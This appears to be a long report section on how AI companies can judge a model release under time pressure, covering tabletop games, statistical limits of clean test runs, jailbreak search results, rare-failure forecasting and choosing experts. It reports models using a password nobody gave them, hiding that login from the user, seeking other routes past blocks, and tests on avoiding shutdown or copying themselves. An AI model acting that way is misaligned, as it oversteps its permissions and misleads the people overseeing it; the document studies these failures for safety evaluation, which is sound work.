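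An AI company could use the two-turn structure. Its managers might agree in the first turn to withdraw a model, then learn in the second that anyone can download an equally capable one. If that would make them reverse their decision, they should find out before a real rival publishes its model's weights.

These exercises and Intelligence Rising produced records of what players did in a game but no data on real release decisions, so they don't show whether playing helped anyone make better decisions later.

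### Finding gaps and training people

A gap in a plan is easier to confirm than a prediction. An engineer can check whether the company really has no way to cut off one partner, even if the invented three-hour game was unrealistic. If the engineer finds a way, the players' brief had simply left it out, and the company has lost very little.

It is much harder to tell how many gaps an exercise has missed. Players find the problems their scenario leads them to, so a scenario about an outage at a hospital supplier will not reveal that the company has no way to contact users in Japan. Organizers can get a rough idea by removing a few steps from a copy of the plan before the exercise and counting how many of the omissions players notice. If players miss most of them, the exercise gives little reason to think the rest of the plan is sound.

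A company also has to fix the gaps an exercise finds. If three successive exercises turn up the same missing phone number, they are detecting the problem but the company is following up poorly. The number of problems still open after three months is therefore a better measure of success than the number found on the day.

Evidence that exercises work as training is harder to collect. The ideal study would compare how similar people, with and without practice, perform in a real emergency. But serious emergencies are rare and researchers can't arrange them, a difficulty that hospitals and fire services also face. Participants can report whether they feel more confident, but confidence is a poor measure of performance, and a team that is confident in a bad plan may act on it faster.

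The facilitators of Intelligence Rising believe the game changes how people think. They report that players became more open to the possibility of dramatic change and more aware of how other parties can frustrate a good plan. These impressions come from talking to players during and just after games. The team has begun a separate study using surveys and interviews.

A vivid exercise can also make people's beliefs less accurate if its scenario is wrong. If AI progress had slowed after 2020, the game's fast timetable would have given players a misleading sense of urgency, and they would probably have found the game just as convincing.

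Training for a specific task is easier to measure. Suppose the people on duty take 50 minutes to cut off a partner's access in a March exercise and 20 minutes in a May one. They have improved at something they may need to do, as long as the May exercise uses a different partner and a different fault. If both exercises use the same scenario, they may only have learned the answers.

### The objection that a game is only a story

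The main objection to role-play as evidence is that a single game produces one story that nobody can repeat. The designer shapes much of that story in advance by choosing the crisis, the parties and the information. A facilitator who expects a race is also likely to find the arguments for a race more convincing. When the story ends badly, nobody can tell whether the plan, the players, the designer or the dice were responsible.

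The usual reply is that a game is valuable for the reasoning it brings out, and its ending hardly matters. This is a good answer for some purposes. In the invented game, the criminal group's player argued that 40 partners meant 40 logins to steal, which would have been true even if the attack had failed. If someone wrote the argument down, a reader who was not there can check it against the facts.

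However, the designer influences the reasoning too. If nobody plays the customers, the group may never hear why a delay would hurt them. Careful notes also cannot undo the effect of a vivid story. Armstrong suspects that decision-makers would find role-play compelling because it shows in detail what might happen, but that detail draws attention to inaccurate forecasts as well as accurate ones. After two hours in a simulated hospital outage, a chief executive may give that risk more weight than a likelier one that nobody acted out.

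Green's experiments answer part of the objection by showing that role-play can be repeated. In the nurses' dispute, 18 of 22 groups reached the same decision as the real parties. A company that runs only one game has chosen to limit cost and time, and could run several short games instead. Repetition cannot correct a biased scenario, so the company also needs a second designer to write a brief for the same decision without seeing the first brief.

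Despite this objection, role-play exercises have several uses. One game is enough to show that something could happen, such as managers disagreeing about who has the authority to shut down a service. It can also produce an option that nobody had considered, or a list of facts to check before launch. People can judge each of these results on its merits afterward. Using games to predict how a partner or rival will respond is also reasonable if several groups act out the same situation and the report includes every outcome.

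The outcome of a single game cannot show how likely an accident is, whether one release plan is safer than another, or whether a model is safe. If the company in the game launches to all 40 partners and nothing goes wrong, the players have learned only that no accident came up in the scenario, the facilitator's decisions or the dice rolls.

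## How much can a few hours without a failure rule out?

Unlike role-play, testing the model itself can give an estimate of how often something goes wrong, but after a few hours that estimate is still very rough. Suppose the coding model in the invented weekend case had completed all 300 overnight tasks without misusing a password. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. At that rate, if the 40 partners together ran 1,000 tasks a day, there would be ten unauthorised logins every day.

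### The chance of seeing nothing

Let p be the chance that the model fails in one trial, and n the number of trials. The chance that it gets through one trial without failing is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chance of failure in another, the chance that it gets through all n is (1 − p)^n.

To find the failure rates that a clean run makes implausible, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

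- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a run of length n with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3/n a 95% upper bound. This does not mean the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower, since that chance also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

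Anthropic's AI investigators ran 2,300 test sessions on Claude Mythos Preview. The sessions did turn up some bad behaviour, but suppose one particular kind of failure had never appeared. With 2,300 independent trials, the upper bound on its rate would be about 0.13%, or one in 770. This is how likely such a test would be to reveal failures of different rates:

| True failure rate | Chance that 2,300 trials show at least one | Expected failures in 10 million uses |
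|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 21% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.3% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 10 |

The failure rates in the lower rows of the table are realistic. When staff used early versions of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of outputs, or one in 500,000. Even at a rate of one in 500,000, testers would need about 1.5 million trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

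Doubling the number of trials only halves the bound. At 300 tasks a night, the weekend team would need 1,000 nights to lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, or one night with 1,000 times as many computers.

### Why the real bound is higher

Anthropic's 2,300 sessions were not independent, because two investigator models each worked through the same set of about 1,150 scenarios. If both sessions on a scenario always gave the same result, Anthropic effectively had 1,150 trials, and the bound would double to 0.26%. If the scenarios fell into 100 groups and the model always behaved the same way within a group, the bound would be about 3%. Testers can roughly estimate how dependent their sessions are by checking how often similar tests give the same result.

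The scenarios also differ from ordinary use. Anthropic wrote most of them by hand to cover unusual situations, and some continue real sessions in which earlier models had acted recklessly. This is a good way to find failures, but the failure rate in these tests is not the rate customers will see. Anthropic notes that reusing old incidents creates a bias, because a new model that was equally reckless in different situations would look safer.

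Another AI model judged each session. If the judge misses half of the failures, the bound doubles again. More sessions of the same kind will not help if the tested model can detect that they are tests.

### Attackers do not choose at random

Random trials are a reasonable way to think about accidents, but a poor way to think about people who look for a weakness, learn from each attempt and reuse whatever works. A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of requests.

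The non-profit FAR.AI compared the two kinds of search on four models, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It drew on more than 60 published techniques and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on over three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology or computer crime. Against each model, it tried 1,000 random combinations of techniques and 500 combinations that experts had guided:

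| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The experts found about 12 times as many failures per attack as random search did on Grok, and 26 times as many on Gemini. A failure rate measured with random attacks would have badly underestimated what a skilled attacker could do.

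Even a result of zero successful attacks needs careful interpretation. If the 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol had been independent random trials, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.2%. But the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for computer crime in every round of its testing before GPT-5.6 came out, some within hours, as the security site Penligent reports from OpenAI's system card. OpenAI fixed the particular attacks the institute reported, so both results may be right. The institute expected more red-teaming to uncover similar methods, though, and FAR.AI's search of published techniques could easily miss a new one.

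An attacker also needs to succeed only once, and can then repeat the method or share it. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 attempts is low for an accident, but it could be high for an attack that someone can automate.

### When a clean result should change the decision

A test affects a release decision only if some possible result would change the company's choice. The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate this.

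Suppose 10% of models like the one under test have a serious flaw. A short red-team session has a detection rate of 40%, so it finds 40% of the real serious flaws. Its false alarm rate is 5%, so it wrongly flags 5% of sound models. A longer session detects 70% and has the same false alarm rate. If the company tested 1,000 such models, it would get these results:

| | Short session | Longer session |
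|---|---|---|
| Flawed models that it flags | 40 | 70 |
| Flawed models that pass | 60 | 30 |
| Sound models that it flags | 45 | 45 |
| Sound models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Chance of a flaw after a flag | 47% | 61% |
| Chance of a flaw after a clean result | 6.6% | 3.4% |

Of the 915 models that pass the short session, 60 (6.6%) are flawed. More generally, the chance of a flaw after a clean result is P(1 − D) / [P(1 − D) + (1 − P)(1 − F)], where P is the chance of a flaw before the test, D is the detection rate and F is the false alarm rate.

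Suppose that releasing a flawed model does 100 units of harm, and that holding back any model does 5. Releasing then does less harm on average only if the chance of a flaw is below 5%. After a clean short session, the expected harm from release is 6.6 units, so the company should hold the model. After a clean longer session, the expected harm is 3.4 units, so the company should release it. Release becomes the better choice when the detection rate passes 55%.

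With these numbers, the short session makes no difference to the decision. A 10% chance of a flaw is already too high, so the company would hold the model without a test, and would still hold it after either result. The session might still be worth running to show engineers what to repair, but nobody should present a clean result as a reason to launch.

The longer session is useful because the company can release the models that pass. Holding every model would mean a loss of 5 units per model. Testing every model and holding only the flagged ones would reduce the average loss to about 3.6 units, including the harm from flaws the session misses. The company should therefore accept a loss of up to 1.4 units per model from the longer session itself, counting both the testers' time and the delay.

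Different assumptions can reverse the advice. If 20% of models had a serious flaw, there would still be a 7.3% chance of one after a longer session without a failure, and the company should hold the model. If the harm were 1,000 units instead of 100, the chance of a flaw would have to be below 0.5% to justify launching, and it would be well above that after either session. The company should therefore write down, before the test, how much harm it assumes a flaw or a delay would cause and which results would stop the launch.

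The detection rate is usually the hardest number to get. A company could estimate it by repeating the session on old model snapshots with faults discovered later, such as the early version of Mythos Preview whose worst behaviour the 24-hour review missed. It would need many snapshots, because finding the flaw in two out of three would leave the rate very uncertain.

If accidental failures occur independently across tasks, a flaw that appears once in 1,000 tasks has about a 40% chance of showing up in 510 tasks and about a 70% chance in 1,200. For a flaw that appears once in 100,000 tasks, the same increase in testing raises the chance only from 0.5% to 1.2%. An extra day of testing could therefore be well worth the wait for the more frequent flaw and almost useless for the rarer one.

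### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

Testers can learn more from a run without failures if they record how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this.

An ordinary test sends each request once and records a pass or a fail. But language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request 99 times may comply the hundredth time. Jones and colleagues measure the chance that a model will comply with each request, which they call the elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sending the same request many times. They can calculate the chance of one specific answer from the probabilities the model gives to each word.

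Testers then use the ten requests with the highest elicitation probabilities to estimate how quickly the highest probability rises as the number of requests grows. They convert q, the elicitation probability of the worst request among n, to a score, −ln(−ln q). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, gives reasons to expect this score to rise in a straight line with ln n. Testers fit the line to the requests they have and extend it to the number they expect after release.

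Suppose the worst of 100 requests works 0.1% of the time and the worst of 1,000 works 1% of the time. Extending the line gives 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 requests and 13% for the worst of 100,000. A team that sent each of its 1,000 requests once might see no failure, even though the forecast implies that with wider use somebody would probably find a request that works about one time in eight.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Some forecasts were very inaccurate, and the average error across all the sample sizes was about a factor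 of 50.

The researchers also tried the method on harmful actions. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in areas such as sales and medicine, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by about 5 percentage points on average. However, a model may behave differently during a long task than it does in a multiple-choice quiz.

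The method assumes that requests after release resemble the ones in the test, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model's replies. Their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many requests as the test, and a release to millions of people could require extrapolating much further.

For a team with one more hour, this research suggests going back to the requests that came closest to failing and sending them many more times. Jones and colleagues' forecasts also helped somewhat in deciding whether to generate more attacks with a cheaper model or fewer with a more expensive one. Choices based on the forecasts were correct 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the choice made a large difference. Always picking the option that was more often correct would have been right 54% of the time.

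To forecast rare failures before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, and had the new model write the last reply. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the resulting estimate that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break the company's rules on harassment. At that rate, if replies are independent, a test would need about 35,000 of them for a 95% chance of containing at least one violation.

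OpenAI checked the method by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and comparing the results with what had happened. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer problems. Replaying real conversations avoids the difference between invented scenarios and ordinary use, but it cannot show what people will not try until a more capable model exists. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method too much.

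### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

The best public evidence on testing time for deliberate attacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which compares two models released six months apart. For the older model, an expert took ten minutes to find and apply an already public universal jailbreak for biological misuse. The newer model took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

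The times also vary widely between models of about the same age:

| Comparison | Easier target | Harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies' models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, different kinds of request | 10 minutes for another kind of misuse | 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Published weights against a well-defended hosted model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The institute's latest published jailbreak time is for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026. The institute's experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious computer-security request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked. An extra day of testing before release could have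 been valuable.

An hour of testing without a jailbreak is encouraging if an expert can usually jailbreak the model within ten minutes, but it provides very little evidence that the safeguards work if an expert usually needs six or seven hours. A company that improves its safeguards therefore has to lengthen its tests as well, or results without a jailbreak will become less informative.

Suppose a team needs seven hours on average to find a jailbreak and is equally likely to succeed in each hour. It would succeed within two hours 25% of the time, within seven hours 63% of the time, and within 21 hours 95% of the time. It would need about three and a half hours to reach the 40% detection rate in the earlier example, and about eight and a half to reach the 70% rate. In practice, people learn as they go, so their chance of success may be lower than this in the first hours and higher later. Each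 of the institute's figures describes one successful attack, which is too little data to estimate how the chance of success changes over time.

The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested by December 2025, so a team should assume before testing that one probably exists. If the team puts that chance at 95%, and a session would find an existing jailbreak 40% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to 92%, even if the test never gives a false alarm. Finding out how much skill, time and money an attack needs is more useful for the release decision than a yes or no on whether a jailbreak was found. FAR.AI's search cost about $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it spent more than $14,200 on each of the other two models without finding any.

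Two sessions of the same length can also differ enormously in how much they cover, because hours of expert time don't include the work done by machines. When one AI system refused a request, the institute's team used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100, a common AI chip, to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Finishing that search in one day would have required about 29,000 such chips.

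### How to use another day

A second day is most useful if it covers different problems. In the invented example, two independent short sessions that each detect 40% of flaws would leave a 4.2% chance of a flaw if neither found one, which is low enough for release. If the second team repeats the first team's attacks, it will probably miss the same flaws, and the chance will stay close to 6.6%.

The AI Security Institute has published a tool called optstop, which stops tests once their estimates are precise or stable and keeps running those whose results are still uncertain. In the weekend case, the team could stop measuring how often the model writes clumsy code and use the computers for password tests.

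Other tests stop too early because they limit how much computing the model can use in each attempt. The institute has found that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears. When outside testers examined Mythos Preview's hacking skills, its results were still improving when it reached the limit. If a model fails at a dangerous task under a tight limit, the team should try again with a higher one before concluding that the model cannot do it.

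The value of waiting also depends on what other people can do in the meantime. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to study models that help both attackers and defenders. If both sides get the model at the same time, defenders may gain no advantage, but giving it to defenders first lets them prepare. The best length for this early access balances the benefit to defenders against the downsides of delaying the wider release.

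Early access for defenders could also change the earlier calculation. Suppose it prevented the same harm as holding the model back, but with a loss of 2 units instead of 5. The company would then prefer early access to a full release whenever the chance of a flaw was above 2%. It would therefore start with the defenders even after the longer session without a failure, which leaves a 3.4% chance of a flaw.

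## How does the participants' expertise change the result?

The choice of participants partly determines how many flaws a red-team session finds and what advice a tabletop exercise produces. With only hours left before launch, participants also rely heavily on quick judgement. A security engineer may think a transcript shows that the model is dangerous, while an executive reads the same transcript and feels that the launch will be fine. Neither has time to prove it, so the chief executive has to decide whose first impression deserves more weight.

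### When to trust a first impression

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition went wrong, while fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied professionals who decide well under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) report that they agreed on most of the many issues where they had expected to disagree.

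They conclude that quick judgement becomes skilled only when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable signs of what is happening or will happen next, and the person has had enough practice, with fast and clear feedback, to learn those signs. A later review by Larrick and Feiler, *Expertise in Decision Making*, describes a consensus among researchers that decision-making expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

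Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Researchers went through cases with them and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A stock trader has much less to learn from, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

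People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he spread the disease and his hunches came true.

None of this research concerned AI releases, but the two conditions help in judging the people a company might ask about one.

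A software security tester meets both conditions for much of her work. She usually finds out quickly whether an attack on a server worked. After some years she has seen thousands of these results, so her immediate judgment that a stolen password would open the billing server deserves a lot of trust. Her judgment of what the model will do next deserves less, because a warning sign she learned on last year's model may not apply to this one.

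Kahneman and Klein believe that professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their job and weaker at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting fraud.

A biosecurity specialist who has worked in a laboratory has seen experiments fail and found out why, so she can judge fairly quickly whether a model's instructions are correct and whether they would get a beginner past a step that usually goes wrong. But deliberate biological attacks are very rare, so nobody has had much practice at predicting whether a particular model would lead to one. In a two-hour session, the company should ask her about the instructions and treat her estimate of the chance of an attack as little better than anyone else's.

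An executive judging a first-of-its-kind release lacks both conditions. No earlier release is a close match, and harm may take months to appear. A launch may have gone well by luck, and if the company holds a model back, it never learns whether the caution was necessary. Real skill at related tasks, such as predicting how customers will react to a delay, can make matters worse, because a hunch about catastrophic harm may feel as convincing as one about customers.

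When signs are this weak, simple formulas often do better than people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, human judges were more accurate in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Much of the formulas' advantage came from applying the same rule every time. But a formula needs many similar past cases, which a new kind of release does not have. The company can instead have an engineer judge whether the access controls work, a biologist judge the instructions, and the executive weigh their answers against the assumptions about harm and delay that it wrote down before the test.

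People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, yet he still felt certain. People tend to feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is thin or repetitive. Three managers who have read the same session report may therefore be very sure of a conclusion that rests on one test.

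A better sign is that someone knows the limits of their competence. Weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback, typically resist requests to judge matters outside their field.

### How experienced people decide quickly

Klein's account of fast decisions comes from his research on the commanders of firefighting crews. He and his colleagues expected the commanders to compare two options. Usually they considered only one, in a process that Klein calls recognition-primed decision making:

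1. The commander recognises a familiar kind of situation, and a plausible action comes to mind.
2. He imagines carrying it out in this particular building.
3. If it seems to work, he does it. If he sees a problem, he changes the plan, and if he cannot fix it easily, he moves on to the next most plausible action.

The commanders could do this because they had built up a store of patterns over more than ten years. Klein and others have since found similar behaviour in military command and in the management of offshore oil platforms.

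In the invented weekend case, the deputy head of security hears that the model has logged in with a password nobody gave it. This looks like a break-in, so she considers changing the password. But she expects that the billing server would then reject every legitimate program still using the old one, so she decides to block the model's account first. She reaches this good decision in less than a minute.

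The familiar pattern could still mislead her. Blocking one login may stop a casual intruder, but a model trying to finish its task may look for another way in, as early versions of Claude Mythos Preview did. In a similar example from Kahneman and Klein, firefighters' experience of other fires had not prepared them for a skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding.

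One mark of expertise is noticing when a case does not fit the obvious explanation. A facilitator can test for this by adding a detail that contradicts that explanation and recording who spots it. If the deputy head of security asks why an intruder would use the billing server only to finish a coding task, she is probably thinking about this case and not the last break-in she handled.

Fire commanders also learn from fires they have only imagined or discussed, which is a good argument for exercises. But the value of this practice depends on the quality of the feedback. Someone who played ten games like the earlier three-hour one, where untested monitoring counted in the company's favour, would learn to rely on that monitoring whether or not it works.

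### Experts and non-experts in the same game

Military and political research provides the best evidence on whether teams with experts make noticeably different choices in role-play, and that evidence is mixed.

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of an invented nuclear power and responded to a mild crisis and then a severe one, which took about three hours in total. About 16% of the players said they had technical or policy expertise in nuclear weapons. This is how teams with at least one such expert compared with the others:

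| Choice | Teams with a nuclear expert | Teams without one |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alert in the mild crisis | 23 of 60 (38%) | 15 of 55 (27%) |
| Nuclear alert in the severe crisis | 39 of 48 (81%) | 40 of 49 (82%) |
| Nuclear attack in the severe crisis | 6 of 48 (13%) | 3 of 49 (6%) |

Teams with and without a nuclear expert had almost identical results on nuclear alert in the severe crisis, and the other two differences are small enough to be due to chance. However, 56% of all players had at least 15 years of professional experience, so the teams without a nuclear expert were not made up of novices. One specialist may also have little influence in a group of six.

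The information in the brief made a clearer difference than expertise did. The researchers told some randomly chosen teams that they could disable the enemy's nuclear command system by hacking it. All nine teams that launched a nuclear attack were in that group. Schneider and colleagues think the hacking tool made players overconfident. A company that tells players its filters "block" dangerous requests could make them overconfident too, whoever is playing.

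Experts may also fail to respond to information that ought to matter. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) presented 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with a simulated crisis near Taiwan and asked them to set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Some teams were told that the weapon was very accurate and others that it was not, but the study found no effect on their recommendations. With so few teams, it could have missed a moderate effect. Still, a company should ask its own experts for advice before and after they see a bad test result, to check whether their advice changes.

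When Green asked experts to forecast real conflicts, those with more experience were no more accurate than the rest.

A well-known contrast between mathematicians and social scientists is hard to interpret because the two groups played different games. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes political and military games at RAND in the 1950s, in which mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons while social scientists held back. The social scientists' version was much more realistic and engaged the players' emotions. According to the article, that was the key difference, so the results do not show that mathematicians are more reckless.

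A larger body of evidence comes from experiments in which people read about a situation and make a choice, and researchers change one detail for some of them. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected studies that ran the same experiment on ordinary people and on elites, such as politicians, officials and military officers. The effect of the changed detail differed between the two groups in only 19 of 162 cases, or 12%.

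Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the basic result but found a problem with its interpretation. Most of the details had no clear effect on either group. The groups responded differently to 43% of the 28 details that clearly affected ordinary people, and to 63% of the 30 that clearly affected elites. These percentages are probably too high, because selecting cases where one group reacted strongly also tends to select cases where the groups differ. But the original 12% is probably too low for situations where new information changes people's minds, which are the situations a release exercise should be about.

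Experts may have better reasons than non-experts even when both make the same choice. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that players bring to a game knowledge of their institutions and a tolerance for risk shaped by their careers, and that some of this may never come up in an interview. In a release exercise, a junior employee and the head of operations might both vote to delay, but the head of operations is more likely to know that the company cannot cut off a single partner.

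There may be few real experts to invite. *Wargame players don't know that they don't know* (2019) warns that the newer a game's subject, the fewer people understand it, and the more players wrongly believe they do. It recommends limiting the number of new ideas in each game, surveying players when they register, and playing repeatedly with the same core group. It also distinguishes two kinds of game. In one, experts look for the best use of something new. In the other, decision-makers struggle with it, which shows what training they need. Both are useful for a release decision, but a company that confuses them may treat beginners' mistakes as evidence about the model.

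### Skill or access?

A red team may find nothing because its members lack skill or because they had no way to see the flaw. In the weekend case, the model did not mention the unauthorised login in its summary to the user. Even an excellent tester would have missed the login if they could see only that summary, but a beginner could have found it in minutes from the server's records.

Organisers can measure what a team can find by planting a flaw in a model. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, teams had a limited time to search a model for a hidden objective known to the organisers. The teams also had different access to the model, so a difference in their results could not by itself show which team had the better investigators.

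A company could separate the effect of skill from the effect of access by giving every team both kinds of access. It would plant two flaws that are about equally hard to find. Half the teams would look for the first flaw using only the chat window and for the second using full records, and the other half would do the reverse. If most teams succeed only with the records, access matters more than skill, but if the same teams succeed under both conditions, skill matters more. With only four teams, one lucky guess could change the answer, so the company should repeat the experiment with other flaws.

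On the day of a session, it is often easier to improve participants' access than their skill. Before looking for a more famous tester, the company should ask the current participants what information or access they lack. They may need the records of the model's actions, a version without filters, or an engineer who can explain an odd result.

### Thousands of visitors at DEF CON

An event at DEF CON, a large computer-security conference, relied on having many participants instead. In August 2023, visitors to the conference could attack language models from leading AI companies. Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, a White House account, calls the event the first public one of its kind. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested models from eight developers, sending about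 74 messages each on average in short sessions.

The public broadcaster KQED reported that organisers set out the challenges on a *Jeopardy!*-style board. Visitors could earn 20 points for getting a model to make false claims about a historical figure, and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group. They attacked the models in ordinary language, so they did not need to write code. Austin Carson, one of the organisers, said that people with different backgrounds speak and think differently.

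That variety can expose failures that a small expert team would probably miss. Suppose a model gives biased answers only to a phrasing that one person in 200 would naturally use. A team of ten has about a 5% chance of including such a person, while a crowd of 2,244 almost certainly includes several. The experts might not think of that phrasing even after a week of testing.

A crowd is much worse at finding attacks that take a long time to develop. An expert has needed seven hours to build a new jailbreak for a well-defended model, and thousands of short sessions would not replace those seven hours, because each visitor starts from the beginning. The organisers could let visitors build on one another's attempts, but then the visitors would soon start to think alike.

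Reading a crowd's messages also takes a long time. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 460 hours to read all the messages from the 2023 event. A company with a day to decide would have to rely on automatic scoring, which may miss the unusual failures the crowd was invited to find.

Points also influence what people look for. Visitors who earn 50 points for bias have little reason to report something strange that is not on the board. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes a later DEF CON challenge from a winner's point of view. The organisers asked instead for major flaws missing from the model card, a short document that describes what a model is supposed to do. They also offered a grand prize for the best single submission. These rules rewarded people for finding out what the developer already knew and looking elsewhere, which takes longer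 than tricking a model once.

### Independence and familiarity

The 2023 organisers wanted testers who might use AI very differently from people who know it very well. Both groups are useful, but experts tend not to use AI in the ways that outsiders do, and outsiders tend to lack the experts' knowledge of it.

Someone who has worked on a model for months knows which of its behaviors are normal, which tests tend to break and where earlier snapshots failed. An outsider might spend the first two hours of an eight-hour session learning this, or investigating a strange reply that turns out to be harmless. But the insider may skip a test for a behavior they assume the model never shows. Anthropic's own evaluations missed incidents that outside evaluators caught in 2026, even though its staff knew the models far better.

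Independence also depends on what people stand to gain or lose. A new employee may have few assumptions about the model but still have a manager who wants to launch on Monday. A contractor who hopes for more work has a similar problem. Someone who left the company last month may know the model well and be fairly free to criticise it, but their knowledge will soon be out of date. Outsiders who stay for months become more useful as they learn the company's systems, but they may also start to share its assumptions.

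In a short session, the company can get some of the benefits of both an outsider and an insider by delaying the insider's briefing. The outsider spends the first hour attacking the model without it. The insider then explains the known faults and helps interpret the results, while the outsider still makes the final decision about what to test next. If the insider dismisses a result as normal, the note-taker should write down the reason. Otherwise the record may omit a real warning that the insider dismissed because they were used to it.

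### Choosing people when only a few can come

On Saturday morning, the company in the weekend case can probably reach only four or five useful people before the evening. It should start with the facts that would change the decision and find someone who can establish each one.

Job titles and sectors are a poor guide to who has the right expertise. Lucas's *Thoughts*, notes by a participant in a US government tabletop exercise on AI security, points out that "public" and "private" each cover organisations with very different data and priorities. A group of companies may include one another's customers, suppliers and competitors. The company is therefore more likely to find the right person by asking for "someone who has handled a software failure in a hospital" than for "someone from government".

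For the coding model, the list might look like this:

| What the company needs to know | Whom to call | What to leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model get into the billing server again? | The engineer who runs the server | Whether the launch is worth the risk |
| Did earlier snapshots do this? | A researcher who followed the training | How serious the finding is |
| What else might the model try? | An outside tester who has never used it | Which of its habits are normal |
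| What would an outage do to patients? | Someone who has run hospital software | How often the model will fail |

The company can check Kahneman and Klein's two conditions in a short phone call by asking, "When did you last judge something like this, and how did you find out whether you were right?" The server engineer may describe three break-ins last year and what the records later showed. A senior manager may answer that all of the company's launches have gone well, which is much weaker evidence of skill because most of them would probably have gone well anyway.

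If an exercise has room for one more participant, someone who knows a different part of the problem will usually add more than a second security engineer, because two engineers with the same training are likely to miss the same things. But when the whole decision depends on one technical fact, such as whether an access control works, it is worth having a second engineer check it separately.

The chief executive may also want a probability, and subject experts are not necessarily good forecasters. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) draws on three workshops that brought together subject experts and skilled forecasters. It also reports considerable disagreement among expert forecasters, so the company should report the range of their estimates as well as the average.

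*Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) draws on 25 exercises with 743 trainees, most of them undergraduates, and reports that simulations built around an organisation's procedures became counterproductive when participants had no shared background. Experts from four different fields who meet for the first time on Saturday may have the same trouble with a company they do not know. They could start with a single page on who runs which system and who can stop the launch, or the company could drop the simulation and ask each expert about their own field.

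If the decision also depends on whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the company cannot reach anyone with laboratory experience, the recommendation should list the biological risk as an open question. The security engineer will probably have an opinion about it, but the chief executive should not treat that opinion as an expert's.

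## What does a deadline of hours do to a group's judgement?

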